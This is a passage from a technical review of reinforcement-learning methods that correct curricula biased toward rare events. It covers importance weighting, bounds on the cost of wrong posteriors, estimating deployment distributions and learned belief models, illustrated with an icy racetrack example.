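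The uncorrected updates probably did so well because the bias did little harm in these tasks. The ant should stay below speed 2 even at the true risk of damage, so training with a 50% risk only strengthens the push toward the right behavior. But on the stretch of road without a brake tap, uncorrected training with ice more than 20% of the time teaches the car to drive slowly. FPO could detect the resulting fall in deployment return, but could correct it only by reducing the ice.

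### Weighting one transition at a time

Some rare events can happen at any step, independently of what happened before. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study mobile services that run on small servers close to their users. When a user moves, the operator has to decide where to run the service next and whether to pay for a backup on another server. In the paper's simulations, a server fails with probability 0.01 in each time slot.

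They use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Their simulator raises the failure probability from ε to ε̂, according to how much failures contribute to the value of the current state. It then multiplies each learning target, meaning the reward plus the estimated value of what follows, by

ε/ε̂ after a failure, and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise.

If ε̂ were 0.5, the weights would be 0.02 and 1.98. Siew and colleagues prove that the version with a table of values converges to the optimal policy for the true failure rate. The proof mainly uses the fact that multiplying each transition's probability in the simulator by its weight gives its true probability.

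These weights average 1 in every state. They correct the odds of what happens next without reducing how much each state counts, so they preserve the extra practice just as history weights do. Computing them requires no posterior because the current state determines the chance of failure. An unseen ice rate that persists for a whole lap is harder to handle, because the chance of ice on the next tile depends on the tiles so far.

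Siew and colleagues tested their method on networks with three and nine access points. Compared with Q-learning at the natural failure rate, it had a lower average cost and a much lower cost when servers failed. When backups were allowed at several locations, its cost in normal operation was higher because it included storing and moving them. In one state of the nine-point network, the learned value was −15 with a backup on a different server, −75 without a backup and −81 with a useless backup on the same server. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because Siew and colleagues say the baselines learned only a uniform or random policy.

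### Reweighted scenarios for robots

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest work from 2025 or 2026. It trains a model to predict which situations will make a robot fail, then collects more data from those situations, such as difficult terrain or pushes from certain directions. It corrects the frequencies by drawing training batches from the stored data in proportion to the ratio of target to collection probabilities. This resampling is another form of episode weighting, so it also restores the target frequencies.

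Because the ratios come from a finite store of data, the correction is only approximate. It can change how often the robot trains on a stored situation, but it can't add one that was never collected. He and colleagues show the effect of poor coverage in a small classification task without importance weights, using two training sets of the same size and with the same ratio of exceptional to ordinary examples. The first set covered ten kinds of exception and one ordinary region, while the second covered one kind of exception and ten ordinary regions. On the nine kinds of exception missing from the second set, a classifier trained on the first reached 77% accuracy, compared with 45% for one trained on the second. On ordinary cases, the first classifier reached only 71%, compared with 92% for the second.

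The full system therefore keeps the original policy and usually switches to the specially trained one only when the predicted risk is high. It reduced failure rates by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tasks and by 8–25% in tests of robots that follow language instructions. The experiments compared risk-guided collection plus reweighting with uniform collection, so they do not show how much the weights contributed.

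## What if the deployment distribution or the posterior is only estimated?

The icy-track experiment used the true distribution of ice and an exact posterior, but most designers will have to estimate at least one of these. A grounded agent can then go wrong because its designer chose the wrong P_dep, because the simulator assigns the wrong probabilities to observations, or because a network trained to approximate Bayes' rule does so poorly. Later observations in the same episode can compensate for a wrong P_dep, but they won't reliably correct errors in the simulator or the network.

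### Which errors does further evidence correct?

Suppose ice occurs on 5% of stretches but the designer estimates 1%. The car's odds of ice stay about five times too low, but one extra slip multiplies them by 8, which more than makes up for the error. With enough taps, the car becomes nearly certain of the right answer from either starting point, unless the starting probability is exactly zero, which no evidence can raise.

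An error in the simulator's probabilities recurs with every observation. Suppose gravel makes the wheels slip on half of all taps on a dry road, but the simulator uses 10%. The car still multiplies its odds of ice by 8 after a slip and by 2/9 otherwise, so a tap with a slip and a tap without one together multiply the odds by 16/9. After 20 taps on a dry road, ten of them with slips, the car puts the probability of ice at 94%, when the correct figure is below 0.1%. If the true slip rate on dry roads were below about 42%, the car would still reach the right conclusion, but more slowly.

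A learned posterior doesn't follow this rule. A network may be accurate after ten tiles but wrong after a hundred if few of its training episodes lasted that long.

### How much can a wrong posterior cost?

The total-variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. When the only outcomes are ice and no ice, it is the difference between the two probabilities of ice.

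Let P be the correct posterior after some history and Q the one the agent uses. Write V_P(π) and V_Q(π) for the value of a policy under each, π_P for the best policy under P, and π_Q for the best under Q. The agent's loss is

V_P(π_P) − V_P(π_Q) = [V_P(π_P) − V_Q(π_P)] + [V_Q(π_P) − V_Q(π_Q)] + [V_Q(π_Q) − V_P(π_Q)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_Q is the best policy under Q. Each of the others compares the same policy under two posteriors. If returns span a range of at most B, the two averages differ by at most TV(P, Q) × B. Therefore

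loss ≤ 2 × TV(P, Q) × B

If training leaves the policy short of the best value under Q, that shortfall is added to the bound.

On the single stretch of road, returns run from −20 to 10, so B is 30. If the car estimates the probability of ice at 25% when it is really 5%, it drives slowly and loses 4.5 in expected return, while the bound allows a loss of up to 12. If it estimates 15%, it loses nothing, because it still drives fast. Any estimate between about 3% and 20% leads the car to choose the right speed before a tap, after a tap that causes a slip, and after a tap that doesn't. Below about 3%, the car drives fast even after a slip, which loses 2.9.

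An observation can also widen the gap between the two posteriors. If the designer estimates the probability of ice at 2%, the starting distance is 0.03. After a slip, the agent's probability of ice is 0.14 and the correct one is 0.30, so the distance grows to 0.16. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the posterior distance, averaged over histories from the true distribution, is at most twice the starting distance. In this example the average is 0.027, because most taps cause no slip and leave both probabilities close to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover biased training. With ice on half the training stretches, slips are common and the average distance is 0.074, more than twice the starting distance. The curriculum therefore concentrates updates where an error in P_dep matters most.

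### How the error grows over an episode

Simchowitz and colleagues also bound the total effect of a wrong starting distribution on Thompson sampling. In their basic setting, an agent chooses repeatedly among actions whose average rewards are unknown but stay fixed for the episode. At each step, Thompson sampling draws one possible set of averages from the posterior and takes the action that is best for that set. Over H steps, replacing the correct starting distribution with one at distance ε changes the expected total reward by at most

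2H²εB

Here B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. The theorem assumes that only the starting distribution is wrong and that the agent knows how rewards vary around their averages. It compares Thompson sampling with itself under another starting distribution, not with the best possible policy.

At each step, the two posteriors are at most 2ε apart on average, so the two versions of the algorithm choose differently with probability at most 2ε. Summing over the H steps of an episode, the proof shows that they diverge with probability at most 2Hε, and a divergence can lower the return by at most HB. The result extends to POMDPs and to other algorithms whose choices change gradually with the posterior.

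The bound is weak for long episodes. The two totals can never differ by more than HB, so the bound adds nothing once H reaches 1/(2ε), which is only ten steps when ε is 0.05. At 1,950 steps, the average time limit in the original Formula 1 test, ε would have to be below about 0.00026 for the bound to add anything. The bound also ignores recovery. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long horizon, Bayesian algorithms should converge to the best policy as long as they start with a little probability on the true environment. Still, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases with many more actions than steps, and a very small ε, in which the loss is close to H²ε/2 when B is 1.

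A grounded policy does not meet their condition, because it can switch abruptly when the posterior crosses a threshold. But the simpler bound still applies at the start of the episode. Total returns can differ by at most HB, so a policy that exactly maximises value under the wrong starting distribution loses at most 2HεB. This bound grows in proportion to the horizon, not its square, because the policy, unlike Thompson sampling, maximises the expected return of the whole episode.

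### Estimating P_dep from samples

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when samples from the deployment distribution are hard to obtain, a designer could estimate the distribution from the available samples, update the estimate during training, and use it in the belief model. They did not test this.

For a single yes-or-no parameter, the designer can estimate the frequency by counting. If ice is truly present on 5% of days, about a quarter of 100-day records contain three icy days or fewer. A designer who relied on such a record would produce a car that does not respond to a slip. With 1,000 days, the chance of an estimate of 3% or lower is well under 1%.

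Estimating an ice rate that varies between tracks takes more information. If the designer checks one tile per track, the data give only the average rate of 1 in 16, which fits both a Beta(1, 15) distribution and a world in which every track has a rate of exactly 1/16. The difference matters because after four icy tiles in ten, the next is icy with probability 0.19 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The designer can tell the two cases apart by checking two tiles per track, since both tiles are icy on 1 track in 136 in the first case and 1 in 256 in the second. Simchowitz and colleagues use this idea to estimate Beta distributions from the average and spread of repeated outcomes. The number of episodes their guarantee requires grows as 1/ε², so halving the error ε requires four times as many episodes.

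Their simulations show why the spread and the correlations are worth learning. Agents had ten steps to choose among six actions, split into two groups with strongly correlated rewards. The performance of an agent that learned only the average of the starting distribution levelled off well below that of an agent that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 episodes of exploration, the second agent did about as well as one given the true distribution.

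*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends this to tasks where actions affect future states. Its agents use earlier tasks to learn a Gaussian prior over the values of actions, and the paper compares them with an oracle that knows the true prior. When an agent must also estimate the prior's spread, it widens the estimate so that an error from limited data does not make it overconfident. The guarantees beat those for an agent with no learned prior after roughly H² tasks if the spread is known and N²H² if it is not, where H is the number of steps per episode and N is the number of episodes per task. With ten steps and 20 episodes, that is 100 tasks compared with 40,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In a simulated recommendation system, both versions came close to the oracle after a short exploration phase. However, these agents get many episodes to learn each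 task, while the racing car gets one lap.

*Priors Matter* (2025) reports a related result for Bayesian deep Q-learning, where the prior concerns the agent's value network instead of the environment. A prior learned from other tasks did better than standard Gaussian and Laplace priors. The paper also notes that the right probabilities for temporal-difference errors are hard to choose, because they depend on the rewards, the environment and the policy.

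More data does not help if the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose a company estimates ice from its test drives but keeps its cars in the garage on half the icy days. It will estimate ice at 2.6%, however many years of records it has, and its cars will drive fast after a slip. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that a policy grounded in a biased estimate of user demographics may still favour some groups. SAMPLR corrects the difference between the curriculum and the stated P_dep, so it will reproduce any error in P_dep.

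### Generating new levels from real ones

Counting is no longer practical when a level has hundreds of parameters, so Garcin and colleagues instead fit a generative model to a sample of levels. Their method, DRED, trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on 512 levels from the target distribution. One network in the VAE compresses each level into a short code, and another rebuilds the level from its code. DRED makes a new level by blending the codes of two real levels and decoding the result. It stores new levels that the agent solves at least once and whose value error is high enough. Early in training, the agent replays only the original levels, and generated ones become more common later.

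The test task was a maze in which the agent sees only the adjacent squares. Moss tends to lie near the hidden goal and lava away from it. The agent can learn to use these clues only if the training levels preserve the association, which a generator that places tiles at random does not. In five training runs per method, DRED had these results:

- On 2,048 new levels from the target distribution, its return was 1.2 times that of the next best method.
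- On 448 levels with layouts very unlikely to occur in the original sample, it solved twice as many as domain randomization, the next best method.
- On mazes with nine times the area, it solved three times as many as the next best method.

PLR⊥ and ACCEL, which generated levels without using the sample, did poorly even on the original 512 training levels. They therefore did poorly because of the shift in distribution, not because they failed to generalise from the training levels. Part of DRED's advantage came from continued practice on real levels. A version that replaced the VAE with ACCEL's random edits still beat every method except full DRED.

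Two papers on robots combine a VAE with real samples in a similar way. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a teacher that takes the robot's latest task and result as input and outputs a code, which the VAE decodes into a new task. With a fixed probability, the robot gets a real task instead. *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also applies the method to a four-legged robot. In both papers, most of the "real" tasks are computer-generated stand-ins. The table shows success rates in simulation. CLUTR is an earlier curriculum method that also uses a VAE.

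| Training method | Wheeled navigation | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Curriculum designed by experts | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CLUTR | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Grounded curriculum | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| Grounded curriculum without real tasks | 76.4% | 74.1% |

The papers report relative gains over CLUTR of 6.8% and 6.1%, which are 5.2 and 4.6 percentage points. The navigation result averages three runs, and a Welch test on the published figures gives p ≈ 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The 2025 paper reports the same navigation figures as the 2024 one, so it is not a second test of that result. In the last row, the VAE had still learned from real tasks, so fitting a generator to a sample was not enough to beat CLUTR. The robot also needed to practise on the sample itself.

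All three methods ground the distribution of tasks but not the value after each history, because the agent still learns from whatever mixture of levels it gets. Suppose a teacher puts ice on half the stretches it generates, while 5% of real stretches have ice. If training uses equal numbers of each, 27.5% of stretches have ice and the car learns to drive slowly. Real stretches would have to make up more than two-thirds of the mixture to bring ice below 20%. Fictitious transitions would lead to the right choice with any mixture.

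SAMPLR and DRED could be combined. Garcin and colleagues point out that SAMPLR needs direct access to the true distribution, while DRED learns an approximation. A learned generator could supply the estimate of P_dep that Jiang and colleagues have in mind. The designer would still need a way to draw levels that fit the agent's history, for instance by generating many levels and weighting each by P(h | θ).

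### Learning the posterior itself

When Bayes' rule is too hard to compute, a designer can train a network to predict the hidden parameters from the history. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing this with recorded episodes that cover a representative selection of settings. If those episodes come from a biased curriculum, the designer needs to apply the importance weights P_dep(θ) / P_train(θ), or the network will learn the training odds.

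The recorded histories also have to resemble those that the agent will produce. The exact posterior does not depend on which policy chose the actions, as long as the policy could not see θ, but the accuracy of a network that estimates it does. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes how a predictor trained in advance and then kept fixed can become unreliable in the situations that matter most, because the agent may reach situations that the earlier policy rarely visited as it improves. For example, a cautious driver's laps give a network few long slides to train on. The paper suggests training on histories from many different policies, or improving the predictor and the policy together.

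The card game Hanabi provides evidence of this problem. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) trains a network to predict a player's own hand, one card at a time, using games from a single fixed policy. A different policy changes which histories occur, and it can also change what they imply about the player's hand, because the partner sees that hand before choosing hints. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) tested belief models on games played by policies that were not in their training data. Models trained on six or twelve policies predicted the hidden cards nearly as well as a model trained on the test policy itself, and better than models trained on one other policy.

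The effect on scores was smaller. One agent averaged 10.3 points out of 25 with unfamiliar partners. Searching ahead raised its average to 11.3 when it used beliefs learned from one policy, and to 12.0 when it used beliefs learned from six. The difference between the last two scores was not significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.08).

Off-Belief Learning, the source of SAMPLR's fictitious transitions, has the same weakness because it trains its belief model on one policy's games and then uses it on the next policy's games. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) deliberately worsened this mismatch in *Off-Team Learning* by allowing two lost lives instead of three and letting impossible hands disrupt the simulated step. The standard belief model then produced a possible hand at only about 83% of steps.

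The remedy keeps the old policy's interpretation but trains the belief model on the new policy's histories. As the new policy plays, the belief model samples a candidate state at each step. The old policy then acts in a simulated copy of that state, and the model learns from the outcome. With this procedure used in half the training games, the share of steps with a possible hand rose above 99.5%. This measure catches only impossible hands, so a model could score well on it and still give the wrong probabilities to the possible ones.

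Another common error is overconfidence. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose memory holds a single best guess about the task instead of a full distribution, and found that the estimated uncertainty implied by such a guess was too low. On an icy track, a belief model of this kind would underestimate how often long runs of ice occur. After four icy tiles in ten, the best single guess for the ice rate is 0.19, which puts the chance of five more icy tiles in a row at 0.0003. The full posterior gives 0.0009, so fictitious transitions based on the single guess would show the car only about a third as many of these runs as they should.
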